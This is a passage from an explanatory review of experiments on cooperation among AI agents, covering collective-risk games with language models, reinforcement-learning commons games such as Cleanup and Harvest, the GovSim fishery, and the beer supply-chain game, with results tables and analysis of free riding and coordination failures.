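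Stating the goal had a much larger effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped giving at zero risk, so their earlier contributions look more like a default for prompts that state no goal than an unbreakable habit. Huynh and colleagues also use the word "default", meaning a pattern of behaviour under a given prompt rather than a claim about reasoning. Grok 4.20 kept giving almost everything even with a selfish goal, but its strong habit still depended on phrasing, since it gave only about 20 under a different rewording of the standard prompt.

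The goal statement made the aim both explicit and selfish, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Telling the models to maximise the group's average payoff would help, because that goal also requires contributing nothing when the risk is zero or 10%. With the selfish goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at 10% risk to the equal share at 90%.

Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the flat contributions. In some games, the researchers questioned one player in separate calls that did not affect play. The models answered all 3,600 questions about the rules correctly. They were also asked whether the average payoff was higher for giving 2 every round and succeeding or for giving nothing and failing. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions in the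 same games hardly changed. A very cautious player could answer this way and still give 20 whenever the risk was above zero, so the zero-risk test remains the stronger evidence.

### Scripted partners and settled outcomes

Huynh and colleagues next placed one model with five scripted partners, without telling it that they were scripted. They found the best response to each script by checking all 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves. The best response is to give nothing if the partners never give, because the target is out of reach, or if they always give 4, because they reach it without the model. If the partners always give 2, the best response is to give nothing when *p* is below 0.5 and a total of 20 units when *p* is above 0.5.

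The models gave something in all 1,000 scripted games. They played optimally in 186, always by giving exactly 20 when that happened to be the optimal amount. Optimal play is a harsh standard, because a player who doesn't know its partners may sensibly give something early to find out how they behave. A fairer test looks only at giving after the outcome is *settled*, meaning that the pool has already reached 120 or can no longer get there. This usually happened by the end of round 6, and no belief about the partners can justify giving after it.

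| Model | Total given: partners give 0 / 2 / 4 | Given after settlement: partners give 0 / 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 / 21.1 / 15.3 | 0.1 / 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 / 20.0 / 10.9 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 / 20.0 / 4.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 / 18.1 / 20.4 | 12.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 / 29.9 / 32.9 | 11.1 / 16.2 |

Three models almost completely stopped giving once it was pointless. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 4.5 units with the most generous partners, which is close to the best that a player still learning about them could do. These three models adapted to their partners but not to the size of the risk, so "without adaptation" is too strong a description of them. For every model except Grok 4.20, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in giving, while risk explained at most 5%, even counting its interaction with partner type. For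 a perfect best responder, risk would explain half of the variation.

Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept giving after settlement. The prompt didn't show the running total, so arithmetic errors could explain some of this. But by the last round, partners who always gave 4 had already contributed 180 units between them, so only a large error would make another contribution seem necessary. These models were probably not checking the total at all.

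### Mixed groups

In another 1,500 games, two models filled the six places in each group. Players in the same group face the same pool and lottery, so whoever gives less earns more. GPT-5.6 Luna earned an average of 14.5 units more than Grok 4.20 when they played together.

Groups that aim for exactly 120 fail if one member gives less than its share. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always succeeded, but replacing one with Qwen3-235B cut success to 11 games out of 30, because Qwen usually skipped the last payment. Five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, which tended to give slightly more than their share, succeeded with Qwen in all 30 games. Giving slightly too much is wasteful when all the partners are reliable, but it protects the group when one is not.

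Three models gave less when they had generous partners. In groups with five copies of Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 16.1 units, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 14.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna gave 10.5. For Claude and Gemini, about 90% of the reduction came after the pool had reached its target of 120, so they were mostly avoiding waste. GPT-5.6 Luna mostly cut its giving while the group was still short of the target, which is closer to free riding.

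### Selection by payoff

If users drop agents that earn little and copy those that earn more, the mix of agents will change. Huynh and colleagues simulated this using the payoffs from their games. In each step, one agent compares its average payoff with that of another chosen at random. The further behind it is, the more likely it is to switch to the other's model. New models enter rarely, so each usually takes over or disappears before the next arrives.

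When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to give less than its partners. Its long-run share of the population was 89% at *p* = 0.1, 66% at 0.5 and 47% at 0.9. At *p* = 0.9, the selected populations reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random.

In a population of 30, with groups drawn at random, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took over almost completely at *p* = 0.5 and 0.9. At *p* = 0.9, a single Qwen3-235B player earned 9.5 units in a group with five Gemini players, who earned 9.2 each. This small lead favors Qwen in a population of six, where all the players are in one group. In a population of 30 with one Qwen player, most Gemini players are in groups without it and earn 20, so Gemini has the advantage, averaging about 18 to Qwen's 9.5. At *p* = 0.1, where missing the target carries little risk, Qwen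 won in both populations.

The general lesson about population size is more reliable than the ranking of models. Qwen's tendency to skip the last payment varied widely with the wording of the prompt, and removing a model from the simulation could change which model won. Group size, which is separate from population size, stayed at six throughout. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used strategies written by language models in a simpler version of the game. They found that imitation of higher earners pushed larger groups towards selfish play and poor collective results.

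### People who delegate to an agent

People can also play through an agent that they program in advance. They choose its strategy before seeing anyone behave selfishly and can't change it during the game, so the agent acts as a commitment. In an experiment with groups of six and a 90% risk, people who delegated succeeded more often than people who played directly (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*).

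A later experiment had less favourable results. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied 115 groups of four with a target of 80 and a 50% risk. Owners could make their agent's contribution depend on what the others gave and have it switch strategy when the pool reached a chosen level. After the first game, the researchers announced a second one and let the owners revise their programs.

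When players could give only 0, 2 or 4 units, delegating groups contributed more than groups playing directly. Delegating groups averaged 91.8 units in the first game and 79.9 in the second, but were not significantly more successful in either. When players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, groups playing directly succeeded 91% of the time in both games, and delegating groups did significantly worse. Delegates contributed in more rounds but divided the contributions less equally.

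Commitment seems to have made people more willing to contribute but less able to reach the target. Someone playing directly can add the last 2 units when the pool is short, but an agent will do so only if its owner planned for it. Delegation may still be better for people who make mistakes as they play, since *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* concludes that choosing the wrong agent is better than making errors directly.

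### Trust in a public forecast

A forecast of what others will do could help a group coordinate if its members trust it. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) simulates a two-action version of the game in which agents receive a public forecast of everyone's choice. Each agent estimates how likely the forecast is to be a better guide than its own expectations, and updates that estimate as outcomes come in. It cooperates only if it thinks its contribution is likely enough to decide whether the group succeeds.

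Suppose ten agents completely trust a forecast of who will cooperate, and the group needs five cooperators. If the forecast predicts that exactly five will cooperate, each of those five sees that the group will fail without their help, and the forecast comes true. If it predicts seven, every agent thinks enough others will cooperate, so all ten defect. A forecaster that learns only from the last round then predicts that everyone will defect. Since one cooperator isn't enough, everyone does defect, and from then on the forecast is always accurate and the group always fails. Góis and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a forecaster for accuracy leads to this kind of failure with high probability when all agents belong to one group.

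They also trained a forecaster to raise the agents' payoffs instead, which improved the results but made the forecasts somewhat less accurate. Trust limits this approach, because agents give less weight to a forecaster that has been wrong.

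## Shared-resource games with movement and time

In the games described so far, the experimenter defines which moves are cooperative, such as choosing C or paying 2 units into a pool. Keeping a river clean or fishing a lake sustainably takes many small actions, most of them neither cooperative nor selfish on their own, and an agent has to learn how to carry them out. Researchers call games with this structure *sequential social dilemmas*. In these games, cooperation is a property of an agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) notes that agents must learn when and where to cooperate as well as whether to.

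### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues introduced this kind of game in 2017 with two examples for deep reinforcement learners. In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and every apple grows back after a fixed time. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits temporarily remove the rival from the game. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition. After 40 million steps of training, players fired more often when apples were scarcer and removals lasted longer.

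In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a single prey animal. When one touches it, every wolf within a set radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Some wolves learned to cooperate by finding each other first and then hunting together, while others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner.

A player's total in such a game depends on hundreds of moves, so there is no payoff table to begin with. Leibo and colleagues recovered one from the trained policies:

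1. They trained some agents in conditions that led to peaceful play and others in conditions that led to aggressive play, and labelled the resulting policies cooperative and defecting. In Wolfpack, they sorted policies by whether the training conditions favoured hunting together or alone.
2. They drew one policy for each player and had the pair play an episode of 1,000 steps.
3. They entered the two totals in the matching cell of a two-by-two table, and repeated the process until the averages settled.

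The table's cells then give T, R, P and S. Most of the social dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive players keep knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player with an aggressive rival never does. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken, depending on the settings. The table covers only the policies used to build it, so it would not show that a player who fires only after being fired on might do better than either type.

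Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, because those behaviours are harder to learn than the alternatives. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes skill, while an agent can pick apples almost without regard to the other player. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because an agent must keep track of its partner. Two games with the same payoff table can therefore lead agents to learn different behaviour.

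The default networks had two layers of 32 units, so the finding is now mainly of historical interest and predicts little about large models. It does suggest that some of the agents in Gathering were peaceful only because they aimed badly. Agents that put more weight on future payoffs defected more in both games, although such patience helps to sustain cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later.

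### Cleanup and Harvest

The two most widely used games for larger groups come from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). In both, each of five players earns 1 point for every apple they eat.

Cleanup is a public goods game in which players contribute by cleaning a river. Apples grow in a separate orchard, and they grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river. Above a certain level of waste, none grow at all. Each episode starts just past that level, so somebody has to clean before anyone can eat. Whoever cleans loses time in the orchard, while everyone who stays there benefits. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version in which the cleaner also loses a point for each cleaning shot.

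In Harvest, cooperating means leaving apples alone. An empty spot can grow a new apple only if others are still hanging within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 0 | 0% | never |

Suppose one apple remains in a patch and six empty spots lie within its range. If no one eats it, a new apple will appear in one of those spots after about 34 steps on average, and growth will then speed up. A player who eats the last apple gains 1 point, but no more apples will grow in that patch for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. A player alone in the orchard would have good reason to wait, but with four others present, someone else may eat the apple first.

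In games with more than two players, a *Schelling diagram* replaces the payoff table. For each number of other players who cooperate, it shows what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting. To draw it, Hughes and colleagues had to force some agents to cooperate and others to defect. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small share in the group's reward.

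In Harvest, an orchard can stay healthy without players restraining themselves. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work on a version of the game with a beam that takes rivals out of play. The learners first explored, then stripped the orchard, and finally learned to use the beam to keep the number of active harvesters down, which made the apples last.

### Changing what agents are rewarded for

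Ordinary reinforcement learners did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues then gave agents an extra penalty for unequal rewards, using a formula from behavioural economics. If player *i* earns *r*ᵢ in a group of *N*, its adjusted reward is

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over the other players *j*. The α term penalises being behind and the β term penalises being ahead. (These are weights, unrelated to the learning rate α.) The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If one player has 10 points and four have 6, the leader loses 0.2 and each of the others loses 5. Because players eat at different moments, the penalties compare running totals that fade with time instead of the rewards from a single step.

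In Cleanup, when all five agents had the penalty for being ahead, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's total reward rose sharply. Cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to shrink its lead because it produces apples for the others. The penalty for being behind did not help in this game.

In Harvest, the penalty for being behind worked much better, and it was enough for one agent in five to have it. Players could fine each other, and each fine took 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target. An agent that had fallen behind fined the players who were eating fastest, which discouraged over-harvesting as it happened. The orchard survived, but the group lost a huge share of its rewards to fines.

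Delaying the penalties removed their benefit. This supports Hughes and colleagues' preferred explanation, that ordinary learners struggle to connect eating an apple now with an empty orchard hundreds of steps later, and that the penalty gives them an early signal. But the penalties also changed the agents' rewards, so the agents were no longer playing the original game. The experiment shows that these preferences are enough to produce cooperation, but it does not make cooperation worthwhile for an agent without them. Agents with only the penalty for being ahead are easy to exploit, which is why nearly the whole group needed it.

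### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can come to depend on one another's habits. In Cleanup, three harvesters may look competent only as long as the same two partners keep cleaning the river. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents more than 80 tests for this problem. Agents train in one of 21 games, including versions of Cleanup and Harvest, and then play it without further learning alongside unfamiliar agents that the researchers trained separately. One of the unfamiliar agents in Cleanup, for example, cleans only if others are cleaning.

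In *resident* tests, the agents under test are the majority, and researchers check whether their cooperation survives a few newcomers. In *visitor* tests, they are the minority and have to fit in with local conventions. A *universalization* test fills every place with copies of a single agent. An agent that harvests but never cleans fails this test, because five copies of it will get no apples.

Training agents on the group's average reward gave mixed results. In a Stag Hunt with movement, some of these *prosocial* agents did about as well as selfish agents in training, but fell closer to random play when placed with unfamiliar agents. They had trained only with cooperators, so they had never learned to deal with a defector. Overall, prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones in this game. In Cleanup, however, they were the only agents that clearly beat random play.

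Melting Pot also includes versions of Harvest with territory. In one version, the apples grow in rooms that a single player can defend, and in another, defending a room takes two players. A player who can keep others out has a selfish reason to conserve, so sustainable harvesting is weaker evidence of cooperation there than in an open orchard.

The 2024 Concordia contest ran this kind of test in language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 teams whose agents described their actions in text, while a game master decided what happened. The five settings were choosing a pub with friends, haggling over fruit, organising a strike, forming an alliance between villages, and a reality show built from games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. All agents ran on the same small model, the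 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so teams competed only on the code and prompts around it.

On unseen scenarios, the average score was 0.43, where 0 is the theoretical minimum and 1 the maximum. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent designed to act rationally. Scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower on scenarios that the organisers had judged in advance to require skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. With only 14 test scenarios, it is hard to be sure that the need for those skills caused the lower scores. Several teams had scored much higher in development, which suggests overfitting, and the model sometimes produced irrelevant text. The contest is better evidence that cooperation transfers poorly to new settings than of how well language models can perform, since the model was small even at the time.

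### Language models sharing a lake

GovSim has a regrowing resource but no map. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

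The stock left after each month's harvest doubles, so the group can take up to half the stock each month without shrinking it. When the lake is full, that is 10 tons per agent. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls to 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, when the group takes all of it. Each agent ends with about 32 tons, compared with 120 if each had taken 10 tons a month for a year.

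A *survival rate* is the share of runs that last all 12 months. Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times:

| Model | Survival rate | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |

The other models never kept the lake going for the full year, and many emptied it in the first month. This was poor play even by selfish standards. If four agents always take 10 tons a month and the fifth takes 20, the lake collapses in the third month. The fifth agent ends with at most 60 tons, half of what it would have caught by taking 10 every month. A selfish agent with such partners should therefore hold back until near the end.

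Among the four models that survived more than 10% of the time, over-use rose by about 22% when the agents could not talk to each other. Adding a newcomer told to care only about its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate from 53% to 33%, though in some runs the other agents persuaded it to take smaller catches.

Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on *universalization*, the moral idea of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. It told agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival time rose by four months. The stated amount may have helped more than the moral idea, because it gave agents the result of a calculation they often got wrong.

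Later studies change who makes the rules and what agents can say. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) adds groups that mix different models. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the conversations and the universalization prompt, so agents must coordinate through their catches alone. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to seize everything left in the pool, so the agents are no longer equal as they were in the original game.

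*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents write fishing laws as short programs and vote on them. In its harshest setting, the lake cannot feed all five however carefully they fish. The agents readily drafted laws that would remove a member to save the rest, but almost never passed them. Restraint and sacrifice seem to be separate problems, so a group that can limit its fishing may still fail when survival requires a sacrifice.

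### Current models in Cleanup and Harvest

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of 2026 models. It put teams of five language-model agents into harder versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Some rules were hidden, such as which pair of tools removes which colour of waste, or how many points an apple is worth at each stage of ripeness. Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules, and agents could carry notes from one trial to the next. They could not talk to each other, and each was told that only its own apples counted. Eight models played three sets of rules in each game.

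In Harvest, every team left its orchard with no apples in every trial. Claude Opus 5.5 made its apples last much longer than the other teams did and earned the most, but from the third trial its agents began to conclude in their notes that saving apples was pointless because others took them. In Cleanup, nearly every team came to rely on fewer cleaners. One GPT-6 Luna agent wrote that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting".

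Guo and colleagues also formed teams from five different models. In Cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one, but Claude's share was far smaller than when it played with copies of itself. In Harvest, Claude stopped limiting how much it picked, and the orchard disappeared as fast as it did with the weaker models.

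The two games differ in what one cooperator can achieve alone. In Cleanup, an agent that cleans can make apples grow and eat some of them, so cleaning can be worthwhile even if nobody else helps. Cleanup therefore gives agents a motive to defect out of greed but not fear, as Chicken does. In Harvest, an agent that holds back alone saves nothing, because the four others can eat whatever it leaves. A model's willingness to cooperate in one game poorly predicts what it will do in the other.

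### Failing to cooperate or failing to learn

If agents strip an orchard of its apples, they may have understood the dilemma and chosen to take the apples anyway, or they may never have learned how apples grow. Most results in these games are ambiguous in this way, a problem that hardly arises in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs written down.

Removing the conflict of interest helps show whether agents do badly because they are selfish or because they can't play the game. Melting Pot includes a cooking game in which players mainly need to work together. None of the agents beat random play in it, even in training, so they had failed to learn the game. In Cleanup, agents rewarded for the group's success learned something useful while selfish ones did not, so the task was learnable and the selfish reward was at least part of the problem. With language models, researchers can run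 a similar check by changing the instructions. Guo and colleagues told some copies of GPT-6 Luna to care about the whole group and others to care only about themselves. All-cooperative teams earned more than all-selfish ones in both games, so the model could play better than it did when told to be selfish.

Piatti and colleagues also tested the necessary skills separately, giving each model 150 problems of each of four types, from basic questions about the rules to estimating a sustainable catch. When choosing a catch in isolation, no model picked a sustainable one more than 30% of the time. Scores on this test explained 92% of the variation in survival time between models. Stronger models tend to do better at everything, so the correlation alone can't show that this skill caused longer survival. But the correlation and the first-month collapses together make poor planning a more likely explanation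 than greed for most of the 2024 failures.

That explanation fits the 2026 models less well. Their instructions for Harvest stated outright that a patch eaten bare would stay bare. Guo and colleagues also recorded how many of the hidden payoffs each agent had discovered, and whether it used them. A selection of the models:

| Model | Payoffs known by the end | Apples eaten at the best-paying stage | Average points per agent |
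|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 13.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78% | 52% | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 8.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 8.3 |

The models had about the same knowledge but played very differently. Eating an apple early for half a point isn't necessarily a mistake, because a player who waits for the full point gets nothing if a rival takes the apple first. Guo and colleagues compared the teams with a scripted player that eats every apple as soon as it can, and most models earned only slightly more than it did.

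In Cleanup, free riding is hard to distinguish from a sensible division of labour. Guo and colleagues measured the *effective number of cleaners*, 1/Σ*s*ᵢ², where *s*ᵢ is agent *i*'s share of the cleaning. This is 5 when five agents clean equally and 2 when two agents split the work equally. A fall from 5 to 2 could mean that three agents are shirking, or that the team has found its two best cleaners. The total amount of cleaning helps distinguish the two. From the second trial to the fifth, by which time agents had learned nearly all the tool rules they ever would, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept up their cleaning and their earnings. Both GPT-6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less, which looks like free riding. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, instead gained cleaners over time, apparently because it was still learning how to use the tools.

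## The beer game

The beer game dates from the 1960s, and business schools use it to teach supply-chain management. In a shared fishery or orchard, a group can fail because its members are selfish or because they plan badly. The standard beer game removes the selfish motive because its four players share a single cost, but groups still do badly.

### The rules

A retailer sells beer to customers and orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each week every player receives goods, fills incoming orders, and decides how much to order (or, at the factory, how much to brew). A player who can't fill an order in full owes the rest as a *backlog* and ships it later.

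*Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) describes a version of the game used with human players. An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the goods take two more to arrive. The factory needs three weeks to brew. Each player starts with 12 units. Each unit in stock costs 0.5 a week, and each unit of backlog costs 1.

Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The other three players see only the orders they receive, and the players can't talk or see one another's stock. In the classic version, customers buy 4 units a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that, and nobody warns the players about the increase.

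### From a small rise to a large swing

In the *bullwhip effect*, swings in orders grow as they pass up a supply chain. A simplified chain shows how this can arise. Suppose orders reach the next player at once, and each player expects sales to stay at the level of the latest order. Each wants its stock, plus goods on order, minus backlog, to cover two weeks of sales. Customers have been buying 4 units a week, so each player has 8 units in stock or on order. Demand then rises to 5 units a week and stays there.

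The retailer sells 5 units and has 3 left. It now wants 10, so it orders 7. The wholesaler ships 7, has 1 left, wants 14 and orders 13. The same reasoning continues up the chain:

| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 13 | 31 | 85 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
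| 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The rise in orders triples at each step, from 1 unit to 3, 9, 27 and 81. The factory then has so much beer that it brews nothing for fourteen weeks. Each player has counted correctly but mistaken a one-off top-up by the player below for a lasting rise in sales.

Players can keep the swings in orders from growing by holding their stock target fixed. Under an *order-up-to policy*, also called a base-stock policy, a player orders enough to bring its stock, plus goods on order, minus backlog, back to a constant level. Each order it places then equals the order it just received. This works if demand is stable and the players know it. If demand may have shifted permanently, as in the classic version, it makes sense to adjust the target somewhat.

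### Sterman's ordering rule

People also amplify orders for a second reason. John Sterman's 1989 study of human players, *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, proposes a rule that fits their orders well:

*O* = max(0, *F* + α(*S′* − *S* − β*L*))

Here *O* is the new order, *F* is the player's forecast of incoming orders, and *S* is its stock minus its backlog. *L* is the *supply line*, the goods it has ordered but not yet received. *S′* is a target, and α is the share of the gap the player tries to close each week. The weight β is the fraction of the supply line the player takes into account, from 0 if it ignores those goods to 1 if it counts them as fully as goods in stock.

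When deliveries are slow, a player that ignores its supply line (the goods it has ordered but not yet received) can order far too much. Suppose goods take four weeks to arrive and a player is 4 units short. If it tries to close the whole gap each week, it orders 4 units four times before the first delivery arrives, 16 in all.

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) reports Sterman's average estimates for people as α = 0.26 and β = 0.34. A unit in stock therefore lowered a player's next order by 0.26, but a unit on its way lowered it by only 0.09. Joo and colleagues simulated a chain of players who follow this rule under stable demand. They measured each company's *bullwhip ratio*, which is the variance of its orders divided by the variance of customer demand. The ratio rose from 0.75 at the retailer to 3.76 at the factory. In a chain that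 used an order-up-to policy instead, the ratio stayed between 1.06 and 1.19, and running costs were less than half as high.

Croson and Donohue tested people in a version of the beer game that removed the usual business reasons for uneven orders, such as price changes and bulk ordering. They also told every player how customer demand was distributed. The bullwhip effect persisted, so uncertainty about how demand was distributed can't be its only cause.

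### Shared costs and separate costs

When the players share one total cost, an order that lowers it helps them all equally and nobody can gain at the others' expense, so the beer game is not a social dilemma. The players still have to coordinate with partners they can't see, and the right order depends on how those partners behave. Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, note that nobody knows the best policy for a player whose partners order erratically. The game therefore tests reliance on a partner's competence more than on its goodwill.

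Charging each player only its own costs creates a conflict. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues give an extreme case in which every player pays for stock but only the retailer pays for shortages. The three suppliers then do best if they never order anything. If customers want 4 units a week and the retailer's shelf is empty, its backlog costs 4 in the first week, 8 in the second and 220 in total over ten weeks. The suppliers could each keep 4 spare units throughout at a combined cost of 60, but they would be paying for stock that benefits the retailer.

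Even when players don't pay for their own backlogs, the beer game isn't a social dilemma in the strict sense, because the suppliers would be worse off if everyone cooperated. The conflict is milder when each player does pay for its own backlog, because a player that orders nothing then hurts itself. But a player still has no reason to consider the shortages or surpluses that its orders cause elsewhere in the supply chain.

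### An early deep Q-network

Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, the kind of learner that played Gathering and Wolfpack, to fill one position in the chain. During training, they gave it feedback on the chain's total cost to keep it from learning to order nothing. During play, it still received information only about its own stock and its neighbours' orders and shipments.

The learning network's three partners followed fixed formulas. When they used an order-up-to policy, the network's orders were close to optimal. When they followed a model of human ordering, the network did significantly better than an order-up-to policy in the same position. The order-up-to policy is therefore not always the best response to erratic partners, and an agent that departs from it hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The tests show that the network can adapt to fixed partners, but they never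 put several learning networks in one chain, so they don't show whether learners can coordinate with each other.

### Language models against students

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had copies of one language model play all four positions. They compared the copies' costs with those of more than 100 students from 12 classes at Georgia Tech who had played under the same conditions.

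Newer models did much better than older ones. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut the chain's costs by 70%, and replacing Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 4 Maverick cut them by 82%. Without any help, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a very small reasoning model, had costs 77% lower. The best configuration gave Qwen-3 4B an improved prompt, shared data and a spending limit, but this only increased the saving to 80%, so nearly all of it came from the choice of model.

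Results differed widely between identical runs, which the averages do not show. The table covers 30 runs per model with the same customer demand. Variation is the standard deviation divided by the average.

| Model in all four positions | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
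| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Long and colleagues found that the retailer's orders varied little between runs, but that orders varied more further up the chain and later in the game. They call this *agent bullwhip*. It appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 units every week. Choosing the most common of 10 or 100 answers for each order didn't fix it, which suggests that the model lacked a stable ordering policy and that random variation in its answers was only part of the problem.

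Further training helped a great deal. The researchers simulated games in groups and made orders more likely when they led to lower costs than in the other games of the group. They tried rewards based on the whole chain's cost and on each player's own cost. The results in the table come from own costs, counted from each order to the end of the game, so their description of this as training on system-level reward is misleading. The training was system-wide in the sense that a single model learned from all four positions.

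When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each position on its own costs, the chain did worse than with the untrained model. Both training methods based players' rewards on their own costs, so a shared reward that discouraged selfishness can't explain the difference between them. A single model that learns from every position may respond better to its neighbours' decisions. The separate models also had to learn while their partners were changing, and each probably learned from about a quarter as many decisions as the single model.

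Capping each agent's total spending on orders at twice total customer demand also cut costs, by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, the researchers report a saving of 3% in one place and 22% in another. In the second comparison, variation between runs fell from 26% to 12%. The cap stops panic buying whatever its cause, but setting it requires knowing roughly how much customers will buy.

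### Sharing information and mixing models

Long and colleagues also had a central agent pass information to the players. Telling everyone the current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini but made stronger models do worse than with current demand alone. Data on stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the swings larger.

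Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found that sharing stock data helped. They repeated Croson and Donohue's experiment with language models, and each team played 32 games of 20 weeks. Customer demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8 (a variance of 6.7). In half of the conditions, every agent could see all four players' stocks and backlogs.

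| Model in all four positions | Median order variance: hidden → shared | Total cost: hidden → shared |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 → 11.1 | 751 → 585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 12.3 → 9.5 | 487 → 407 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 → 20.7 | 642 → 586 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 13.9 → 11.9 | 567 → 412 |

The different settings may explain part of the disagreement. Long and colleagues used the classic jump in demand, where a supplier benefits most from knowing what customers are buying now. Jiang and colleagues used a stable pattern of demand, so the main thing an agent didn't know was the state of its partners. But they also instructed the agents that saw the shared data to make "globally optimal decisions", and some of the improvement may have come from that instruction.

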